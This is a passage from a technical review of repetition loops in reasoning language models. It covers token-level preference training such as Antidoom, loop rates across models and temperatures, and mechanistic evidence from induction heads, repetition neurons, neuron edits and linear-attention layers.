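$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \log\left(1 + e^{\,m - \Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_c w_c}$$

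The weight $w_c$ equals $(m - \Delta_c)/m$, limited to between 0 and 1. *Jais 3* sets the margin $m$ to 2. An alternative one point behind the rejected token then has a weight of 1, and one that leads by a point has a weight of 0.5. Once the lead reaches two points, the weight is 0 and training stops increasing the lead. A two-point lead makes the alternative about 7.4 times as probable as the rejected token.

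A second part of the loss penalises squared changes in the logits relative to the original model. It penalises changes to the rejected and chosen tokens less than changes to the rest of the vocabulary. In *Jais 3*, the logits of the rejected and chosen tokens can move by half a point without penalty, and moving all the other logits by one point is penalised 32 times as much as moving all of these by one point. The penalty applies to logits because probabilities have to add up to 1. Lowering one token's probability raises the probability of others, so a penalty on probabilities would also affect tokens that have nothing to do with the loop.

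DPO can also train on single tokens, but with only one chosen token per example. Liquid AI uses several chosen tokens so that training doesn't replace one overused token with another. If "So" were the chosen token in thousands of examples, the model might start looping on "So".

Having several alternatives to the loop token also makes it possible to train less. Liquid AI stops training when the chosen tokens beat the rejected one about 35% of the time. This can be enough because greedy decoding avoids the loop token as soon as a single alternative becomes more likely. Training for longer tended to damage the model and often created new loops.

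Paech and colleagues used FTPO to remove 83% to 92% of the banned stock phrases from Gemma-3-12B's stories, and writing quality stayed within 1% of the original. DPO training on the same pairs removed 80% to 82% of the phrases and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points. These results may not carry over to loops.

### Which tokens begin a loop

Liquid AI counted the rejected tokens in the examples from the early LFM2.5-2.6B checkpoint.

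| Token at the start of the first repeat | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| " the" | 2,277 | 11.39% |
| " So" | 902 | 4.51% |
| "Alternatively" | 644 | 3.22% |
| "Wait" | 511 | 2.56% |
| " But" | 493 | 2.46% |

The reflection words "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But" together begin only about 8% of the loops, fewer than " the" alone. Tokens outside the top five begin three quarters of the loops. This seems at first to count against accounts that give reflection words a central role, such as Duan and colleagues' suggestion that attention to these words drives statement loops.

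But the count covers only the point where the copying starts. In the example about 17 × 24, the model turns back at "Wait", in the middle of the repeating unit, but the table would record "17". The surge of reflection words that Duan and colleagues observed before the loop is compatible with almost any token at the start of the first repeat.

The shares also partly reflect how common each word is. "The" is the most common word in English, so it would often come first even if loops began at random positions. If, for example, "the" makes up 5% of the tokens in a trace and "Alternatively" makes up 0.1%, then "the" begins loops about twice as often as chance would predict, and "Alternatively" about 32 times as often. Liquid AI doesn't give these frequencies, but it regards both kinds of word as "overtrained" tokens that a model falls back on when it is uncertain. The table shows that most loops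 in this model don't start with "Wait", but reflection words may still be unusually likely to start a loop when they appear.

### Loop rates before and after

After retraining, the share of responses that looped fell from 10.2% to 1.4% for the LFM2.5-2.6B checkpoint on hard mathematics and coding prompts, and from 22.9% to 1% for Qwen3.5-4B on reasoning-heavy prompts under greedy decoding. Benchmark scores rose for both models. Liquid AI attributes the gains entirely to the reduction in loops, since the training examples teach no mathematics or programming. That is plausible, but changing how often a model writes "Wait" or "So" could also affect traces that never looped. Comparing scores only on problems where neither version looped would settle whether it does.

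These figures come from the method's own developer. The best outside evidence is in *Jais 3*, which applies Antidoom to six models after supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns to imitate example responses. The tests used 3,061 held-out prompts, mostly mathematics, code and chat, with a limit of 22,000 tokens. The rates are averages over temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and Liquid AI's rule determines whether a response counts as looping.

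| Model | After fine-tuning | After Antidoom | After later reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais-3-0.9B | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Jais-3-3.7B | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Jais-3-7B | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Jais-3-32B | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Jais-3-MoVA-36B-A4B | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Jais-3-375B-A23B | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

The method works on models far larger than those Liquid AI tested. The 36B and 375B models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, improved least in relative terms. That may be because the training left most of their weights frozen.

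The same program found the loops for training and counted them in the test, so any loops it can't detect are missing from both. It looks for repeating units of up to 1,024 characters. In tests of Qwen3.5-9B, an individual developer, jiguack, found a trace that repeated a 228-word cycle 71 times, and the program would probably miss a cycle that long.

#### A re-measurement on Qwen3.5-9B

jiguack trained a compressed version of Qwen3.5-9B with FTPO, using examples of longer cycles and repeated self-checking as well as short loops. The first published results were unreliable, because 70 of the 100 test problems had also supplied training examples. In August 2026 jiguack repeated the tests on 153 problems from MATH-500 that had supplied none. jiguack also withdrew a claim that compressing the model's cache caused the loops, because the model looped just as often without compression.

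With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the recommended version reduced the share of clean problems with loops from 48.4% to 19.6% and raised accuracy from 54.2% to 68.0%, or roughly one extra correct answer for every two loops removed. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it reduced the share with loops from 57.5% to 34.0%, raised accuracy from 72.5% to 86.9% and made the average response almost half as long.

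Retraining reduced loops, but much less than in Liquid AI's tests. A repetition penalty of 1.1 on the untrained model removed more loops, leaving 12.4% at the shorter limit, but accuracy reached only 63.4%. These results come from one person's experiments, and two training runs with identical settings differed in accuracy by six points on 100 problems.

### Temperature after retraining

Before retraining, the LFM2.5-2.6B checkpoint scored better as the temperature rose and loops became rarer. After retraining, it scored best with near-greedy decoding and worse at temperature 1.0. Qwen3.5-4B showed the same pattern.

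A higher temperature reduces loops but also makes the model choose less probable tokens, which are more often wrong. The benefit outweighs the harm only when loops are common. Raising the temperature therefore makes sense for a model that loops, but the better scores at high temperature do not prove that randomness helps a model reason.

*Jais 3* reports that after fine-tuning, Jais-3-7B looped on 18.8% of responses at temperature 0.1 and 7.7% at 0.6. After Antidoom, it looped on between 1.1% and 1.9% at the three temperatures tested, and looping was now slightly more common at the higher ones. The other five models showed the same reversal. The training objective could explain this. If it leaves the loop token with a probability of 30% and raises one alternative to 40%, greedy decoding never picks the loop token, but sampling at temperature 1 still picks it 30% of the time.

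Near-greedy decoding may not be best for every retrained model. Liquid AI tested only two small ones. The Jais 3 models now rarely loop at any temperature tested, but the recommended temperatures for their high-thinking mode are still 0.7 for Arabic and 1.0 for English.

### Evidence about the cause

If Antidoom removes most loops with a change at the first repeated token, then the text before a loop doesn't make it inevitable. The model's 20 most probable tokens at that point include one that avoids the loop.

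A small change is probably enough because it comes early in the loop. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) finds that within a few repetitions the chance of escape can fall so low that the loop is effectively locked. Suppose the loop token has a probability of 60% at the first repeat. Lowering its logit by 2 relative to the alternatives reduces that probability to 17%. If the probability has reached 99.9% later in the loop, the same change reduces it only to 99.3%.

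Retraining is an imprecise test. Each example concerns one position, but the new weights apply to every token the model writes, and thousands of examples may have taught it to copy less in general. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) changed the text instead of the weights. They used a Llama model that doesn't write reasoning traces and had it continue 1,000 texts. Where a continuation became repetitive, they replaced the first two tokens of the repetition with likely alternatives and let the model go on. Under greedy decoding, the share of repetitive continuations fell from 26.6% to 10.8%. With top-p sampling it fell from 5.9% to 0.7%, although some of those continuations might not have repeated on a second attempt anyway. Changing two tokens can therefore keep a model out of a loop, but under greedy decoding about two fifths of the repetitive continuations stayed repetitive.

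None of this explains why the loop token was so probable in the first place. Pipis and colleagues' account, in which an easy step back becomes more probable than several hard steps forward, fits the results well. Antidoom lowers the probability of the step back and raises that of many alternatives at once, much like the training margin that removed loops in their graph experiment. But it doesn't teach the model which alternative is right. If their account is correct, some of the traces that no longer loop should end in wrong answers. This is consistent with jiguack's finding of one correct answer for every two loops removed.

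Liquid AI also found that new loops can appear after the first round of training, starting from other tokens at other points, and that a second round reduces loops further. In jiguack's test with the longer limit, 46 problems stopped causing loops and 10 started. This suggests that the rejected token often only starts the loop, while the model's difficulty with the problem remains and sometimes leads it into another loop. The low loop rates after one round show that a new loop replaces the old one in a minority of cases, at least for loops the program can detect.

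A useful control would apply the same training at random positions in the looping traces. If that removed nearly as many loops, the position of the first repeat would matter less than the model learning not to copy in general.

### Training on whole responses

Liquid AI had already reduced loops by other means in January 2026. *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, the company's announcement of a small reasoning model, describes DPO on whole responses. For each prompt, the model generated five sampled responses and one greedy response. The response that a judging model scored highest became the chosen response. If there was a looping response, it became the rejected response regardless of its score. The company also penalised repeated word sequences during reinforcement learning.

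| Stage of LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| Mid-training | 15.74% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.98% |
| DPO | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.36% |

These rates come from a set of "representative prompts", so they can't be compared directly with Antidoom's, but they do show that targeting a single token isn't the only way to remove nearly all loops. Reinforcement learning helps even without a repetition penalty, because a response that never reaches an answer earns no reward for being correct. Antidoom's main advantage is that it takes less compute. *Everything I Learned Training Frontier Small Models* (Labonne, 2026) reports that the DPO stage started from about a million prompts, and reinforcement learning has to generate new responses throughout training.

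Supervised fine-tuning barely changed the loop rate here, although its examples contained no loops. In *Jais 3*, it raised the average loop rate from 8.2% to 13.8%. Training on examples without loops is evidently not enough to prevent them. Labonne, who leads pre-training at Liquid AI, likewise doubts that distillation from a teacher that doesn't loop would stop a small student from looping, but he has not tested this.

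The two approaches can also be used together. Liquid AI's May 2026 release note, *LFM2.5-8B-A1B*, describes an earlier version of the token-level training, followed by reinforcement learning that discouraged excessive use of restart words such as "Wait".

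## Whether reasoning loops share mechanisms with classic text degeneration

Antidoom, which Liquid AI based on a method for removing stock phrases from ordinary prose, removes most reasoning loops. This raises the question of whether a reasoning loop is the same fault as GPT-2's repetitive text or a new one that looks similar. If it is the same fault, researchers can reuse what they know about the parts of a model that cause repetition. If reasoning loops start differently, that knowledge may help to stop a loop but not to prevent one.

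### Three views

Duan and colleagues argue that circular reasoning is a new fault, "unlike traditional model degeneration", because the generated text acts as a logical premise for its own repetition. They compare it to a software deadlock. In a trace, a doubt might lead to a check that ends in the same doubt.

In their review of earlier research, they are more moderate and seem to describe looping in reasoning models as an old fault with a new trigger. They write that looping originates in classic degeneration and re-emerges in reasoning models because these models reflect and work by trial and error. They add that the repeated text is meaningful, so it gets past the filters that remove simple copies from training data.

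Liquid AI treats loops as ordinary "repetitive degeneration" and attributes them to three combined causes: overtrained tokens that a model defaults to when it is uncertain, self-reinforcement, and low-temperature sampling. None of these requires a chain of thought. In this view, loops are common in reasoning traces because hard mathematics and coding problems make the model uncertain. *Jais 3* adopts the same explanation.

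Pipis and colleagues take a middle position, in which errors in learning start the loop and the growing confidence known from earlier models then strengthens it. They also think restating and backtracking in reasoning traces affect a model much as repetitive training text did in the study by Li and colleagues.

All three groups therefore accept that repetition reinforces itself, and they disagree mainly about what starts it. Even on that question, Liquid AI considers the explanation by Pipis and colleagues similar to its own. The claim about logical premises is the most distinctive but the hardest to test. One could take a trace in which a model keeps restating an idea and replace each restatement with the same irrelevant sentence. If the model fell into a loop just as easily, the meaning of the repeated text would matter little.

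### How repetition reinforces itself

Researchers can measure self-reinforcement by writing the repetitions themselves. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee and colleagues repeatedly added the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place" to a fixed opening and recorded the probability of each token. The probabilities rose quickly, then levelled off near 1. The model hadn't generated any of the repetitions, so their presence in the context was enough to cause the rise.

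Others had described the effect before reasoning models existed. According to *Jais 3*, Jin Xu and colleagues (2022) found in *Learning to Break the Loop* that each repetition of a passage makes another repetition more likely. Pipis and colleagues also cite Chiang and Chen (2021), who related repetitive text to exposure bias, the mismatch between training on human text and generating from the model's own output.

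#### Induction heads

Attention layers contain several units called heads, which each compute their own attention weights. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. A head in the first layer adds information about A to the hidden state at B. When A appears again, a head in the second layer can use this information to find B and copy it. In the invented loop about 17 × 24, such a head would make "me" more likely after "let".

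Induction heads are also useful. According to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), Olsson and colleagues gave six lines of evidence that these heads are a primary mechanism of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. One is that the heads appear at the same point in training as a sharp improvement in this ability.

A simplified calculation shows how an induction head could cause self-reinforcement. Suppose the head gives each matching position 100 times the weight of any other token, and the context contains 1,000 other tokens. With one earlier copy of the passage, the matching position receives about 9% of the head's attention. With ten copies, the matching positions together receive half. Suppose also that the loop token would have a probability of 5% without the head, and that the head would add 10 to the token's logit if all its attention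 went to the matches.

| Earlier copies | Attention to the matching positions | Probability of the loop token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% |
| 1 | 9% | 12% |
| 3 | 23% | 35% |
| 5 | 33% | 60% |
| 10 | 50% | 89% |
| 20 | 67% | 98% |

In this example, greedy decoding is sure to continue the loop after five copies, because the loop token then has more than half the probability. The head doesn't explain the first few copies. The calculation works for any text, whether a sentence about a cemetery or a step in a proof.

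#### Repetition neurons and features

Repetition has been linked to the feed-forward layers as well as to attention. Hiraoka and Inui (2025) identified "repetition neurons" in these layers, which process each position separately, and found that changing the neurons' activations could control the probability of repeated tokens.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) compares the effects of switching off each kind of component in models given prompts with ten examples. On test items that depended on a pattern in the prompt, switching off repetition neurons reduced recall, the share of correct items that the model found, by 40% to 68%. Switching off induction heads reduced it by 50% to 77%, and switching off both reduced it by more than 90% on three of five tasks. The paper concludes that induction heads play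 the larger role and that the two are complementary. The tests did not measure how often models loop, but they show that deleting the components that copy could make a model worse at using patterns in its prompt.

*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature can combine the activity of many neurons, so it may capture a tendency to repeat that no single neuron represents.

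### What keeps a loop going

Once a loop has begun, reasoning models behave much like earlier models. In both, the next token becomes nearly certain and attention changes in similar ways. Xu and colleagues published attention maps for prompts that did not call for reasoning, and in these maps many heads across several layers concentrate on a small part of the repeated text. Duan and colleagues saw attention to repeated text grow in reasoning traces.

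Classic repetition and statement loops also both become much rarer as temperature rises. Numerical loops are less sensitive to temperature, so they resemble classic repetition less in this respect. Some of them may be correct strings of digits, which a higher temperature shouldn't change.

These similarities are weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than they seem. The graph experiments by Pipis and colleagues showed that if a model's training data contains even a few looping examples, the model should predict that a loop will continue. Any good predictor, however it is built, should therefore assign a higher probability to another copy as the copies accumulate. Two models could do this with different attention heads and neurons.

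### What starts a loop

Reasoning loops differ most clearly from classic text degeneration in how they start. On LoopBench, statement loops are rare in base and instruction-tuned models. In reasoning models, they are usually more common on hard problems and often follow a period of semantic repetition.

But the models in such a comparison also differ in training data and response length, and a shorter response has fewer chances to loop. Pipis and colleagues note that ordinary models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct also loop on AIME problems, though less than the corresponding reasoning models.

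#### The same model with and without thinking

Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) make a better comparison in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*. They tested four of Google's Gemma 4 models, which can answer with or without a chain of thought. In eight prompts, they asked for factual lists, such as the 88 constellations or every episode of a television series. Each model answered each prompt eight times in each mode, at temperature 0.7 with a limit of 1,536 tokens.

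They counted two kinds of loop. In one, a string of 5 to 40 tokens repeats at least three times at the end of the response. In the other, at least four consecutive lines are identical apart from their list numbers.

| Gemma 4 model | Loops with thinking, of 64 | Loops without thinking, of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 6 | 7 |
| E4B | 6 | 8 |
| 26B | 6 | 4 |
| 31B | 13 | 1 |

On the same prompts, a chain of thought made the largest of the four models loop much more, but the other three looped about as often without one.

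In both modes, the loops also occurred on the harder prompts. All 51 came from three prompts, which asked for the constellations and the episodes of *Firefly* and *The Wire*. List length doesn't explain this, because the 151 original Pokémon caused no loops, while E4B without thinking looped in seven of eight attempts at the 14 episodes of *Firefly*. The models often failed to recall the next episode title and repeated one they had already given.

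This resembles the explanation by Pipis and colleagues, with recalling the next title as the hard step and repeating an earlier one as the easy step. It also means that the increase in loops on harder tasks isn't unique to reasoning traces.

Repeating an idea in different words before the loop starts may be more specific to reasoning. In one list that E2B wrote without thinking, the first 47 constellations were mostly right, and then every entry from 48 to 88 was "Volans", with no doubt or rewording beforehand. With thinking, the 31B model would name an episode, reject it and name it again until it was repeating the same words. This fits the order that Duan and colleagues described, but these are only examples.

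#### Numerical loops

Numerical loops start more like classic repetition. They occur in every type of open model, and Duan and colleagues attribute them to periodic digits filling the recent context rather than to a reasoning impasse.

In long division, the next digit can follow logically from earlier output. In 17 ÷ 24, for example, the remainder 8 gives the digit 3 and leaves 8 again, so every later digit is also 3. But gpt-oss-20B repeated an incorrect block of digits for 1 ÷ 193. That block couldn't have followed from the arithmetic, so copying is a better explanation for that loop.

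### Interventions in a looping model

A direct test would be to switch off known induction heads, repetition neurons or repetition features while a reasoning model is looping. No published study seems to have done this. Lazaridis and colleagues come closest, by removing whole layer components during loops and then editing individual neurons.

They began with one looping response per model, recorded with thinking on. At the loop, they set the output of each attention or feed-forward component to zero, one at a time, and measured the probability of the next loop token. In E2B's loop, the token "Scor", the start of "Scorpius", had a probability of 0.99997. This fell to 0.017 without the feed-forward output of layer 13, to almost zero without the attention output of layer 14, and to 0.002 without the feed-forward output of layer 15. No other layer had much effect.

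The result for layer 14 is consistent with attention copying the loop token. But removing the output of a whole attention layer doesn't show whether induction heads are responsible, or whether the layer does something else that the prediction depends on.

The best edits for preventing the loop were in layers 10 and 12, which were not the most influential layers. Removing neurons in layer 15 made the model settle on a different constellation. The main neuron in layers 10 and 12 changed the probability of "Scor" by less than 0.0001 at any single position, but Lazaridis and colleagues think this small effect accumulates over hundreds of tokens. This is another sign that the start of a loop and its continuation may depend on different parts of the model.

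#### One edit for both modes

The results for E4B are the best evidence for a shared mechanism. Lazaridis and colleagues ranked neurons using a loop with thinking on, then switched off three of the model's 430,080 neurons, all in layer 18. On new random seeds and six prompts not used to choose the edit, loops fell from 9 to 2 of 48 responses with thinking and from 9 to 0 without. Five random edits of the same size left 4 to 8 loops with thinking and 7 to 10 without.

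So the same few neurons contribute to loops in both modes. The test wasn't fully independent, because the researchers chose the edit after trying the candidates in both modes, and four of the six new prompts were rewordings of old ones. The loops also involved failures to recall a list, so the neurons might play no part in a loop about a mathematical proof.

The evidence from the other models is weaker. Across all four, loops fell from 46 to 12 of 384 responses, but the edits for the 26B model and for E2B with thinking did no better than random edits. The neuron rankings also varied widely from one loop to another, even for the same prompt. Lazaridis and colleagues conclude that they haven't found a universal loop circuit.

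#### What remains when the copying stops

The table shows what can happen when an edit suppresses verbatim repetition in the larger models, run with longer limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. It covers the three difficult prompts, with thinking on and no repetition penalty. Each row combines 48 responses.

| Model | Repetition until the limit | Endless self-correction until the limit | Natural ending |
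|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, original | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 31B, original | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |

The edits reduced verbatim repetition, but fewer responses ended naturally. In many traces, the models instead kept rejecting their own answers in new words, with remarks such as "Let me start over". This suggests that a reasoning loop can combine a failure to make progress with copying that turns this failure into identical text, and only the copying looks like classic text degeneration.

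The edits may have caused some of the self-correction, though. In the constellations task, the original 31B model often finished with an alphabetical check before giving its answer. With the edit, the model usually skipped this check and kept going. At the shorter limit, the number of complete lists fell from five of eight to one of eight.

Qwen3.5-4B showed a similar pattern after Lazaridis and colleagues retrained it with Antidoom. They tested it on 400 prompts at near-greedy temperature, with a limit of 4,000 tokens. By Liquid AI's counting rule, loops fell from 181 to none. But on 113 of the 181 prompts that had led to loops, the retrained model still reached the limit. Some of these responses were probably making progress and needed more tokens, so we can't tell how many were stuck in semantic repetition.

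Another test could be to train a probe only on repetition in ordinary prose, then apply it to a reasoning model's hidden states before and during a loop. If the probe detected the loop only after the wording began to repeat, this would support a shared mechanism for the copying but not for how the loop starts. A positive result would still be weaker evidence than an edit that stops both kinds of loop.

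### Loops in models with few attention layers

Most explanations of how a loop continues rely on ordinary attention, which gives a model access to every earlier token. Newer Qwen models use it in only a quarter of their layers. Qwen3.5-4B has eight groups of four layers, and each group has three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. *GLiDE* (2026) reports the same proportion for Qwen3.8-27B, with 48 Gated DeltaNet layers and 16 attention layers.

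A model evidently doesn't need ordinary attention in every layer to loop, since Qwen3.5-4B, which uses it in only some layers, looped often in Liquid AI's tests. But those layers might be enough to cause loops, so the result doesn't rule out an explanation based on attention.

#### How a linear layer stores repeated text

Gated DeltaNet is a form of linear attention. It doesn't keep a separate record of every token but stores the past in a matrix of fixed size, $M$. At each token, it updates the matrix with a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$:

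$$M_t = g_t\,M_{t-1}\big(I - b_t\,k_t k_t^{\top}\big) + b_t\,v_t k_t^{\top}$$

The number $g_t$ controls how much of the old memory remains, and $b_t$ controls how strongly the new value replaces whatever the layer had stored under the same key. The layer reads from the memory by multiplying the matrix by a query.

Suppose a loop writes the same key and value in every cycle, the key has length 1, and nothing fades or interferes with it. If the memory held nothing under this key at first, then after $n$ copies it returns

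$$M k = \big(1-(1-b)^n\big)\,v$$

With $b = 0.5$, the layer recalls 50% of the value after one copy, 75% after two and 97% after five. Further copies add almost nothing. In the earlier induction head example, by contrast, every copy added another matching position, and attention to those positions was still growing after ten copies.

A linear layer can therefore help sustain a loop, but it may respond differently as the number of copies grows. Real linear layers have many heads, overlapping keys and changing values of $g_t$ and $b_t$, so this argument is only a reason to measure them separately.

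#### Which layers direct the copying

Attention maps could also miss part of the process. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) studied how Qwen3.5-9B looks up a word in its prompt. The prompt listed eight pairs such as "mango=wood", and the model had to give the value of one key. An attention layer retrieved the answer, but the linear layers just before it determined which entry it looked for.

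To show this, they took the output of those linear layers from a prompt about one key and inserted it into a prompt about another. The model then answered the wrong question in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the prompt format, even though the dictionary and the written question hadn't changed.

Copying the next word of a loop is also a kind of lookup, so the work may be divided between layers in the same way. If so, an attention map would show where the model reads the repeated text, but not which layers direct it there. This is a guess, because Zeng and colleagues did not study loops.

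When they removed the outputs of the same three linear layers, the attention layer's focus on the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers made up for the loss. A loop might likewise survive the removal of a component that normally helps sustain it, so looking for the cause by removing components could miss it.

Removing all layers of one type is too crude a way to find out what causes loops. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports the effect on perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, for the base version of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Perplexity was 7.6 for the intact model, 625 without the six attention layers and 268,337 without the 18 linear layers. This doesn't show that a linear layer matters more than an attention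 layer, because three times as many linear layers were removed. And if a model can no longer write ordinary text, we can't learn what causes loops from the fact that it doesn't loop.

#### A more selective test

Duan and colleagues made their main internal measurements on two models that use ordinary attention in every layer, and they acknowledge that other architectures need checking. In Qwen3.5-4B, researchers could compare hidden states across cycles in all 32 layers but draw ordinary attention maps for only eight of them.

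Researchers could also use the two kinds of memory to separate possible causes. In one run, after a loop starts, they could delete the repeated text from the attention cache, as LoopGuard does, and leave the linear layers' matrices unchanged. In a second run, they could restore the matrices to their state before the loop and leave the cache unchanged. In a third, they could reset both.

If clearing only the cache stopped the loop as effectively as resetting both the cache and the matrices, the explanation based on attention would probably apply to these models too. If the loop continued until the researchers also reset the matrices, the linear layers would be helping to sustain it, and a method like LoopGuard would need to reset the matrices as well.
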